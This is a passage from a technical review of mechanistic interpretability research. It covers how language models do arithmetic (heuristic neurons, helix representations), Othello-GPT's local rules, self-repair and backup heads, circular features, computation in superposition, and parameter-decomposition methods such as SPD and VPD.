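Some of these neurons directly raise the logits of answers that fit their pattern. Others respond to one operand and pass information to later layers. For "226 − 68 =", several neurons each raise the logit of "158" a little, and together they make it the top answer.

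An automatic procedure assigned the neurons to types. To test a neuron against a rule that k prompts fit, it took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active or, for neurons that promote answers directly, contributed most to the correct answer. It counted a match if at least 60 per cent of those prompts fitted the rule. By this standard, 91 per cent of the neurons matched at least one heuristic. The standard is loose for broad rules and much stricter for narrow ones. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron with no preference would score about 50 per cent on that rule, and a mild preference would be enough to pass. Only a tenth of sums end in 5, so a neuron with no preference would score about 10 per cent on that rule.

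The ablations are better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero, accuracy on prompts that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and fell less on other prompts. In a second test, they used only a prompt's numbers and its correct answer to decide which heuristics should apply. Removing the neurons for those heuristics damaged the answer far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply. A model that sent every sum through the same few steps would probably not fail so selectively.

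Pythia-6.9B has public checkpoints from training, so the heuristics could also be followed over time. The analysis ran from step 23,000, the first examined checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, to the last checkpoint, at step 143,000. The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, those already present accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

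### Working through 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model well outside the size range of most work described here. Lindsey and colleagues used the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which trace a prediction through transcoder features. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and another determines its last digit.

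Neither path has to carry a digit. The last digits, 6 and 9, always give a sum ending in 5, so the candidates are 85, 95, 105 and so on. Suppose the other path estimates the sum at 92. The nearest candidate is 95, which is the correct answer even though the estimate was off by three. The estimate only has to be within five of the true sum. If it had been 89, the nearest candidate would have been 85, so a model that adds this way should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten.

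Each path fits this report's definition of a heuristic, because it recognises a pattern and can't give the answer by itself. But a short procedure also describes what the paths do together for all two-digit sums: estimate the total, work out the last digit, and take the number nearest the estimate that ends in that digit. Whether this counts as an algorithm depends on how each path works. The last-digit path could be a table with a separate entry for each of the 100 digit pairs, or a single operation that works for all of them.

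### Adding by rotation

A single operation can do this: modular addition, which is addition that wraps around. On a dial with ten equally spaced marks, each mark is 36 degrees from the next, so the digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues proposed that one-layer transformers trained on modular addition work like this, a method now known as the Clock algorithm. The network represents a number a by cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), where T is the number of marks on the dial. It can then find the position of the sum with identities such as

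cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

This is a compact algorithm in the full sense, because the same formula handles every pair of numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025) looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation at a number's position is close to a fixed linear map of nine quantities: the number itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

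To test whether GPT-J uses the helix to compute a + b, the researchers ran the model on a sum with a different first number. They replaced the activation at that number's position with the one their formula gives for a, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to a + b rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer, for addition and for two tasks where the helix worked less well.

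| What they inserted | a + b | a × 1.5 | a ÷ 5, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real activation for a | 8.34 | 7.86 | 5.48 |
| Helix formula | 7.21 | 5.16 | 4.55 |
| Nine principal components of the activation | 6.13 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 4.84 | 4.55 |

Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most, so they are a strong baseline. The helix beat them on addition but not on the other two tasks, which suggests that the model also represents numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

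In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for a and b to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the logit of the answer. At some layers, the nine-number helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the final position's activation better than 27 principal components did.

But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the middle step, where the model multiplies the cosines and sines, and they note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate it in the one-layer model either. Other researchers have found that some one-layer transformers add on a dial using a different method, called Pizza. Finding helices for a, b and a + b therefore doesn't establish how the model computes the sum. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and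 Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods working together.

### One computation or two?

The two papers seem to contradict each other, since both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B but one found heuristics and the other found an algorithm. Some of the disagreement could come from the prompts. The study that found heuristics used numbers up to 300, and GPT-J answered 23 per cent of additions correctly. The other used numbers up to 99 and added instructions to the prompt, and GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent correctly. But both studies based their main tests on sums the model got right, so the difference in accuracy can't fully explain the disagreement.

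Much of the conflict disappears at the level of single neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) were enough for 80 per cent of the prompts. They described the input to each neuron as a sum of linear terms and cosines in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods. The fitted inputs gave about 75 per cent of the performance of the real ones.

A neuron that applies a threshold to such a cosine behaves like a heuristic. Let s be the sum, and suppose one neuron is active when cos(2π(s − 95)/10) is above 0.9. This happens only when s ends in 5, so Nikankin and colleagues would label it a digit-pattern neuron. A second neuron with the same threshold but a period of 100 is active for sums from 88 to 102, and they would label it a range neuron. Only 95 in that range ends in 5, so the two neurons together could identify the sum, as the two paths in Claude 3.5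 Haiku do.

Both accounts predict that a model's wrong answers will tend to be off by exactly ten, so finding such errors wouldn't settle which account is right. To see why the helix predicts this, suppose the model scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(2π(s − c)/T) for the four periods, with equal weights for simplicity. When s is 95, the answer 95 scores 4.00, while 94 and 96 score 1.12. But 85 and 105 score 3.81, because ten is a multiple of every period except the longest.

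Low reuse of neurons across sums doesn't show whether a model combines many heuristics or runs one algorithm, because different sums would activate different neurons even if all those neurons took input from the same nine-dimensional helix.

The two accounts still differ. A neuron that depended only on a cosine with period 100 would repeat its response every hundred, so one active for answers from 150 to 180 should also be active from 50 to 80. Nikankin and colleagues found range neurons but don't mention such a repeat. If these neurons don't repeat, they would need the helix's linear term or something outside the helix. The main difference is that Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered set of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe two stages joined by a shared representation of the sum. Inserting a helix for a + b succeeds, which supports the second description, at least in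 GPT-J. Nobody knows how the first stage produces that helix, so that stage could itself be a large collection of heuristics.

### Local rules in an Othello model

Othello-GPT is a cleaner case because the rules of the board game Othello are known exactly. It is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on random legal games to predict legal moves. A move is legal if a straight line runs from an empty square over one or more of the opponent's pieces to one of the player's own. Linear classifiers can determine from the model's activations whether each square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's, and changing that information in the activations changes the moves the model predicts.

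*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes how the model might compute the board and the moves. When a player moves to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule in the first two layers shifts the model's estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct it. The model's estimate for a square often moves back and forth between layers, as we would expect if it were adding up rules that are usually but not always right.

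The researchers listed 1,036 patterns, each a line of pieces that makes one move legal. Individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected groups of these patterns, covering 75 per cent of them almost perfectly and 91 per cent under a looser standard. Removing a pattern neuron from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 per cent on average, so the evidence that the model uses each one is fairly weak. Removing one from the last layer raised the probability by 15 per cent. The researchers suggest that the last layer evens out the probabilities because every legal move was equally likely in training.

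All 1,036 patterns follow from the one-sentence rule above. Each pattern pairs an empty square with the player's own piece at the other end of the line. There are 336 such pairs along rows, 336 along columns and 364 along diagonals. One commenter on the report drew a comparison with circuits that add binary numbers in a fixed number of steps, where every gate does something trivial and no single gate looks like addition. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description can generate the whole list of rules. If it can, the list may be an algorithm carried out in parallel.

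By this test, a perfect set of pattern neurons would count as an algorithm. Othello-GPT's set is imperfect, and about one in ten thousand of the model's top predictions is an illegal move. It would be useful to compare its error rates on mirror-image positions. Equal rates would suggest that the model learned something like the general rule, and unequal rates that it learned each square separately.

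The case for heuristics is stronger for computing the board itself. The obvious method is to replay the game move by move, but that can take 60 steps and the model has only eight layers. The model also can't start from the board it computed at the previous move, because it finishes that board only in late layers, too late for the early layers at the next position to use it. Approximate rules that work in parallel may be close to the best this architecture can do.

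Other networks trained on board games seem to do more than match patterns in the current position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, internally represents its best future moves. In some positions, its choice of move depends heavily on these representations. Leela is a transformer but not a language model, and it might have learned many familiar sequences rather than a general method for looking ahead. Even so, rules about sequences of future moves would be very different from the simple triggers found in arithmetic.

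### Are heuristics easier to describe?

On an optimistic view, heuristics are the easiest kind of mechanism to describe faithfully. One layer can compute only fairly simple functions, such as looking up a fact or combining two conditions, so people should be able to break its computation into rules they can state. Each rule has its own trigger and effect, so researchers can check it without tracing the whole network. Any set of rules will do if it matches the computation, leaves out nothing important and makes sense to people, even if it doesn't use the model's own variables. It would then matter less that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features.

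The arithmetic results partly support this. People could label most of the important neurons, and the labels predicted which prompts the model would do worse on when those neurons were removed. But simple rules are also the easiest for researchers to find, so their successes may make such rules look more common than they are. Without a limit on the number of rules, the argument would also fit any model, because a separate rule for every input would describe it perfectly.

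The number of rules therefore matters. There are 90,601 additions with two numbers from 0 to 300, and Nikankin and colleagues needed about 3,200 neurons for them. A table of answers would have 28 times as many entries, but the reduction is smaller than it looks because each neuron has its own strength for every input and its own effect on hundreds of possible answers. Some neurons also feed into later ones, and 3,200 neurons form about 5.1 million pairs.

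The labels also leave out how strongly each neuron boosts the correct answer, which decides whether the model gets a sum right. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost. Based on the labels alone, we would have expected the model to do better on the sums it got wrong.

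A long list of rules would be much easier to handle if a short description could generate it. In Othello, the definition of a legal move generates the patterns. For addition, the best candidate is the helix, since one line and four periods can produce both range rules and last-digit rules, though it doesn't account for everything the neurons do. There is no comparable description for ordinary text yet. Nguyen's rules follow a short recipe (keep, drop or replace each token), but every rule also needs counts from the whole training set, and the recipe doesn't determine which rule the model's next prediction will follow.

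## Which computations are spread over many components or dimensions?

Nikankin and colleagues traced most of the arithmetic heuristics they found to single neurons. Other computations can't be traced this way, and researchers call them "distributed." They use that word for four different situations, and an SAE helps with only some of them.

| What is spread out | Example | What an SAE can do |
|---|---|---|
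| One variable over many neurons | Two hundred neurons each respond slightly to plural subjects | Learn the shared direction as one feature |
| One function over many heads or layers | Several heads each raise the logit of "Italy" a little | Describe the activation at each layer, but not how the contributions arise |
| Redundant copies of a function | A second head copies a name when the first one fails | Very little, since the copy may be inactive until something breaks |
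| One variable over several dimensions | The days of the week lie on a circle | Cover the circle with many features, which someone then has to group |

For functions spread over layers or heads, cross-layer and multitoken transcoders are a partial remedy.

### Backup heads

The best-known example of redundant copies is in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model does the name task described earlier, in which "Mary" should follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found 26 attention heads that together find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Three "name mover" heads each do the last step by attending to "Mary" and copying it.

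Ablating all three name movers reduced the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers identified the eight most influential of these backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two copied "John".

This makes it hard to say when a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model, then compared the two. If the circuit contained everything the model uses, both should get worse by the same amount. Their performance was similar when the removed heads were random or all of one type. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two up to 3.09 logits apart, compared with an average logit difference of 3.56 in the intact model. A circuit can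 therefore be quite faithful and still leave out many of the components the model can use as backups.

### Why removing one part can understate its role

Suppose heads A and B can each add 2 to the correct logit, but B does so only when A's output is missing. Ablating either head alone leaves the logit unchanged, while ablating both lowers it by 2. Someone who tested one head at a time would wrongly conclude that both are useless. Researchers call B's compensation for A self-repair.

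*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured how later layers compensate when an attention layer is disrupted. It used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, larger than most models in this report. On 1,209 prompts about facts, the researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt. In some cases, a later attention layer then raised the logit of the model's top answer more than it otherwise would. Late MLP layers, which often lower that logit, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit.

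Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random units and so encourages backups. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair in that model must have some other cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text, in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later layers. They define

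self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect).

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many late heads showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

Part of this comes from normalisation, which has nothing to do with backups. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows:

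Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δ(direct effect).

In an invented example with a logit of 15, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. By a rough estimate, normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Replacing a head's output with zeros can distort the scale the most.

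Another part comes from neurons that cancel what earlier heads wrote. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often do much of the cancelling, but different prompts involve different neurons. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

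These cases need different corrections. Where neurons cancel the head's output, ablating the head gives the right net contribution, while its direct effect overstates it. With a true backup, ablation understates what the head does in the intact model. With normalisation, much of the compensation is a side effect of the ablation.

The "backup" heads in GPT-2 small may be misnamed. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated, and that they start doing so on the name task if they receive the input of the earlier name movers. One explanation is that each layer improves a running guess, and the first head capable of a task performs it and leaves a signal that it is done. Rushing and Nanda call this speculative, and other heads don't seem to compensate when heads that find the previous token or an earlier match are ablated.

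Self-repair is rarely complete, so ablation usually still finds the most important parts, though it is less reliable for borderline ones. When Marks and colleagues ablated agreement features in Pythia-70M, nothing fully replaced them, but McGrath and colleagues left open whether models ever repair the loss of individual features as they repair the loss of a layer.

### Several routes to one fact

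A function can also be spread over heads that work in parallel. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia 2.8B, and found four kinds of contribution to the answer "Italy".

Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the logits of many countries, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also raise the logits of many answers of the right type. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to both "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 1.5 to both "Italy" and "Spain". Each group alone leaves two answers tied, but together they give "Italy" 3.5, "Rome" 2 and "Spain" 1.5.

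A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues could split each head's direct effect into a part from the subject and a part from the relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject part was on average more than ten times the relation part. Under this split, a mixed head makes two separate contributions through one component.

The subject heads sometimes promote wrong answers. When the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, for example, a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". We would expect this from a rule that depends only on the name, and it helps explain why related but wrong answers rank highly in the model's output. So this computation is spread over components, but people can describe the pieces. It is closer to the collection of heuristics than to the picture in which everything depends on everything.

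### The lookup that nobody could take apart

Subject heads can read "basketball" at the token "Jordan" only if earlier layers have put that information there. In the 2023 project *Fact Finding*, Google DeepMind researchers tried to explain how earlier layers do this in Pythia 2.8B, using the names of about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

They first reduced the problem to a small part of the model. Attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the surname, and MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the sum of the two into a representation of the sport. This reduced model got 86 per cent of a filtered set of names right. The MLPs have to do something nonlinear, because a linear function f would satisfy

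f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan),

and knowing that the first two play basketball says nothing about the other two.

The simplest explanation was that individual neurons each detect a full name, as in ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), and write everything the model knows about that person. Three tests went against it:

- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers hurt performance, so the layers build on one another.
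- Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another.
- Neurons that directly affected the answer did respond more to full names than their separate responses to each half would predict. But in the median neuron only about 23 per cent of this extra response arose in the neuron itself, and earlier layers had already computed the rest.

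The team's other hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a unique code, which later layers look up. The MLPs did break up the linear structure of the names. However, if early layers only scrambled names, a linear classifier should not be able to read the sport until the lookup begins, but it read the sport increasingly well from layer to layer. The MLPs also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. A mixture of scrambling and lookup fits these results, but it is so flexible that the researchers could not find a good way to test it.

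The one fairly clear neuron, in layer 5, is more active for baseball players. Ablating it raised the model's loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responds to "External" in "External links", and most of the computation had no comparably clear neuron.

One reason for the failure may be that there are few meaningful intermediate steps to find. No rule connects Tim Duncan's name to basketball, so a network can memorise these pairs without such steps. The researchers had not tried SAEs and doubted they would help much. An SAE might provide features for "Michael", "Jordan" and "plays basketball", but it would not explain how the neurons get from the first two to the third. The researchers suggested treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying how later layers use its output. This is sensible in practice, but it leaves part of the prediction unexplained.

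### Variables that lie on a circle

Some variables resist SAEs because one direction is too few. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a test for whether a representation in several dimensions is really one variable. It is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude might be like this.
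- The representation is a mixture of separate cases, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. A separate direction for each breed of dog would qualify.

A representation is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition. Seven days equally spaced around a circle come close to being irreducible, because knowing one coordinate always narrows down the other considerably and no single line contains a large share of the days. Real data never meet the conditions exactly, so the researchers score how closely a representation meets each one.

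"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for features that need more than one dimension by grouping SAE features with similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, three of the 1,000 groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined score of how multi-dimensional each group was. The paper also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

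An SAE can represent points on a circle with fewer active features by splitting the circle into pieces. Feature activations can't be negative, so covering a plane takes at least three directions, and most points then need two active features. If the points are days of the week, a separate feature for each day reduces this to one. A variable that can take any value on the circle is harder to represent with one active feature. If n features are equally spaced around the circle and only one can be active, a point halfway between two of them is 180/n degrees from each, and the squared error is sin²(180°/n) of the squared radius. That is 19 per cent for 7 features, 5 per cent for 14 and 1 per cent for 28. A larger dictionary therefore keeps splitting the circle, even though the model has only one variable there.

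Individual features can have accurate labels, such as "Tuesday", but the labels leave out the order of the days, which the model needs to complete "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues gave 49 such prompts to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which answered 31 and 29 correctly. On the equivalent task with months, the models answered 125 and 143 of 144 prompts correctly.

To test whether the models use the circle, the researchers fitted a plane in which the days lie on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's point on that circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

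The plane found from SAE features also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the logit difference towards the new answer by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted to the task. When reused at layer 6, the SAE plane still produced a shift of 2.32, while the fitted plane had no effect. In this case the SAE represented the right variable, but only as a group of features.

GPT-2 small answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, so although its circles are clear, this task gives no evidence that it computes with them. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and could not say whether such variables are rare or their method misses them.

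In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger production model, tracks the number of characters in the current line to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents this count along a curve in a few dimensions, and different features cover different stretches of the curve. Attributing a line break to just one of these features would therefore capture the count only approximately.

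### Computing more functions than there are neurons

The familiar form of superposition is storing many variables in few dimensions, but a layer can also compute new variables in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that a layer can compute the AND of every pair of m yes/no variables with about m^(2/3) neurons, apart from logarithmic factors, if only a few of the variables are true at once. For 1,000 variables, m^(2/3) is 100, while using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons.

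The trick is to give each neuron j a random subset Sⱼ of the variables and let it detect whether at least two of them are true. A simple version is

hⱼ = ReLU(Σ_{i in Sⱼ} xᵢ − 1).

Averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both u and v gives an estimate of "u and v". Suppose each subset contains a tenth of the variables, and 50 neurons contain both u and v. If only u and v are true, all 50 give 1, so the average is 1. If u and some other variable w are true but v is false, about five of the 50 subsets contain w, and the average is about 0.1 instead of 0. If v is false but u and five other variables are true, the average is about 0.5, which is hard to tell apart from a case where "u and v" is true. The scheme therefore works only when few variables are true at once, and even then its output is noisy.

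No single neuron here computes a particular AND, and removing one of the 50 neurons barely changes the answer. Yet the whole method can be described in two sentences, so a computation spread over many neurons can still be simple, provided someone finds the right description.

This saving has a limit. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves the bound by Adler and Shavit mentioned earlier, under which n neurons can compute at most about n² / log n outputs. The bound holds because the weights have to record which functions to compute. Specifying one of the m! ways to reorder m variables takes about m log m bits, and a layer with n neurons has about n² weights to store them, so m can't grow much faster than n² / log n. The bound does not apply to computing every pairwise AND, because that is one fixed task and the weights need not record a choice of pairs.

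If language models compute like this, each result comes with small false signals from other active variables. An SAE that keeps only a few features would leave most of this noise in its error, and a wider dictionary would not remove it, because the noise is small, dense and different for each combination of variables. This would fit the error floors that both Gao and colleagues and Engels, Smith and Tegmark extrapolated for large SAEs. If the noise is useless to the model, though, it can't account for all of the error, since Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that restoring even the nonlinear part of the error improved predictions.

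### How far the theory applies

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examine the interference that comes from storage alone. If F directions share d dimensions and a linear map reads each one at full strength, the average squared interference between two of them is at least

W = (F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

For the Pythia-70M dictionary with 32,768 directions in 512 dimensions, W is about 0.0019, so typical interference is at least √0.0019 ≈ 0.044. If 15 other features are active at strength 1 and their effects have random signs, the total interference is roughly √15 × 0.044 ≈ 0.17. A threshold can remove much of this interference.

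Borobia and colleagues found that random directions have almost exactly this minimum interference, although some researchers had taken closeness to it as a sign that training arranges directions efficiently. They measured 40 released matrices, 24 from SAEs and 16 from a language model's MLP layers. All had more interference than random directions, exceeding the minimum by 0.6 to 20 per cent. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model were within 0.7 per cent of the minimum. The excess therefore seems to come from what the model learned, perhaps because related variables, such as the days of the week, have similar directions.

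There is some evidence that training alone can produce computations shared among neurons. In an experiment by Elhage and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, a small network learned to output the absolute values of more variables than it had neurons. Several neurons jointly computed each output, and where one neuron raised the wrong output, another suppressed it.

This may tell us little about language models. The constructions assume yes/no variables and very large networks, but many real variables are continuous and occur together. The solutions that small networks learn also depend on the training loss. In Borobia and colleagues' small networks, training on squared error gave 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, while training on the fourth power of the error gave almost exactly the minimum. The athlete lookup in Pythia 2.8B is closer to a real test, but 1,500 facts are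 too few to determine what roughly 50,000 neurons do.

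## Can a model's weights be split into simple parts?

SAE features don't explain how the MLP layers get from an athlete's name to a sport. They describe activations, which are only the results of what the weights and nonlinearities compute. Some researchers have therefore started to break up the weights themselves, an approach called parameter decomposition.

Parameter decomposition avoids a weakness of transcoders, which can produce the right output by the wrong mechanism. It only divides up matrices that the model already has, and its parts run through the model's own neurons and attention heads. The same method works for both attention and MLP layers.

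The approach assumes that a model uses only some of its weights on each input. This is easy to see in simple cases. When a ReLU neuron outputs zero, the weights leading out of it have no effect, and weights that read a certain direction do nothing when the activation has no component along it. Finding the pieces that a model uses as units is much harder, because a weight matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways.

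### From whole copies to rank-one pieces

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), was designed to split a model's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any input. Each component was as large as the whole model, so 10,000 components of a 67-million-parameter model would contain 670 billion numbers. APD also used gradients to estimate which components mattered, and such estimates are often inaccurate. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many components to keep active.

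Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these huge components with rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix has the form u vᵀ. It takes the dot product of its input with v and writes the direction u in proportion to the result. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) writes each weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Each term is a parameter subcomponent. For an MLP matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, a subcomponent has 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix has about 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the subcomponents represent computations in superposition.

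SPD also replaced the gradient estimates with a small trained network that predicts how necessary each subcomponent is for a given input. Training weakens the unneeded subcomponents by random amounts and penalises any resulting change in the model's output. This method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including some on which APD had worked poorly.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers. The method was first applied to a two-layer model that had to find an earlier copy of a special token and repeat whatever followed it. SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit, with a single subcomponent in each of five of the six query, key and value matrices. The second layer's value matrix had 11, probably because it must carry the identity of one token out of 128, which is too much for one direction.

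Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active. Suppressing one that was active on "Woods" in the first MLP layer made "golf" much less likely, but the model still output "Tiger Woods" when prompted for golf's most famous athlete. Because two sentences use so little of the model, training can put new computation into the unused subcomponents. Christensen and Smith tried to discourage this by replacing only some layers at a time. The result is a promising sign that the method can find facts in the weights, but it doesn't explain how GPT-2 stores thousands of them.

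### What counts as an unneeded part

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to apply this line of methods to a whole language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), starts from the same rank-one subcomponents and adds a remainder Δ for each matrix, so that the subcomponents and the remainder sum exactly to the original weights.

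Next, a separate transformer takes the model's activations as input and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 1 means that removing any part of the subcomponent would change the output. A value of 0 means that removing some or all of it should make no difference. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

Each subcomponent is then multiplied by a mask

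m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g = 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g = 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent can be fully on, fully off or anywhere between. With g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.7. The model runs with these masked weights, and its output should match the original for every possible choice of r.

This is much stricter than removing all the unneeded parts together. Suppose part A adds 2 to a logit and part B subtracts 2 from it. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would look unneeded if they were only removed together. But removing either one alone changes the logit by 2, so the model is using both, and VPD has to give both a high importance.

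Without this requirement, a decomposition could score perfectly while explaining nothing. For each training text, one could invent a component that produces the model's output on that text, and mark it as needed only there. One more component, never marked as needed, could make the total equal the original weights. Keeping only the needed component would then give the right output on every training text, but the decomposition would be a lookup table. VPD rules this out because the invented components would interfere with one another as soon as some of the unneeded ones were switched back on.

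### Why the masks need an adversary

Nobody can test every choice of r, so SPD sampled them at random, which can miss serious faults. For example, 100 supposedly unneeded parts might include 50 that each add 0.1 to a logit and 50 that each subtract 0.1. Their total effect is zero when all are on or all are off, and typically about 0.3 away from zero under independent random masks. But keeping the 50 positive parts and removing the other 50 changes the logit by 5.

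VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts r by gradient ascent to damage the output as much as possible. During training, the adversary starts each batch of text with the values of r from the previous batch and improves them slightly.

The full training loss has five terms.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the adversary's masks |
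| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | The importance values, each raised to a power p and added up |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that the model needs on many tokens |
| Remainder size | The squared entries of Δ |

The first two terms measure the change in output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In the third term, p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the needed subcomponents.

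The fourth term is needed because one rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs. If s is the number of tokens on which the model needs a subcomponent, the penalty is roughly s · log₂(1 + s). If one subcomponent does two jobs, each on a different set of 100 tokens, its penalty is 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530. Splitting it into two subcomponents with one job each lowers the total to about 1,332. The third term is the same in both cases, so it would not favor the split on its own.

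The network that predicts the importance values is an awkward part of the design. Its published dimensions imply that it has over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it was used on. VPD may identify the right subcomponents for a token, but nobody can tell from this network why they matter for that token and not for others.

### Ten thousand pieces of a small language model

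Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They used VPD to decompose its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding, which has more than half the parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 ended up live. The model needed about 205 of the live subcomponents, or roughly 2 per cent, at each token position.

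The table gives the loss and the pretraining compute recovered when the subcomponents run without the remainder.

| Weights used | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
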